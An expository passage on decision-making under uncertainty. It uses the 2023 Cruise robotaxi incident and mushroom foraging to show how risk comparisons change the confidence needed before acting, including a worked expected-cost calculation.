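A standard safety manoeuvre can also be the wrong response to an unusual accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its programming required after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because she was still under the car.

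Sometimes the agent can take a smaller step, as rats do when they nibble a new food and wait to see whether it makes them ill. This works only if a small mistake does little harm and its effects appear quickly. A death cap mushroom meets neither condition, since half of one can kill an adult and the first symptoms usually take at least six hours to appear.

If every option is risky, the agent has to compare the risks. Suppose a famine has left only unfamiliar mushrooms, and the forager has a 30% chance of starving if he refuses one. Refusing now costs 300 on average, so he should eat if

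p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1,000 > −300,

which holds when p is above about 70%. His knowledge of the mushroom is the same as before, but the confidence he needs has fallen from 99.9% to 70%. If he recognises that the mushroom is new but fails to notice the famine, he will keep to the old threshold and may starve.
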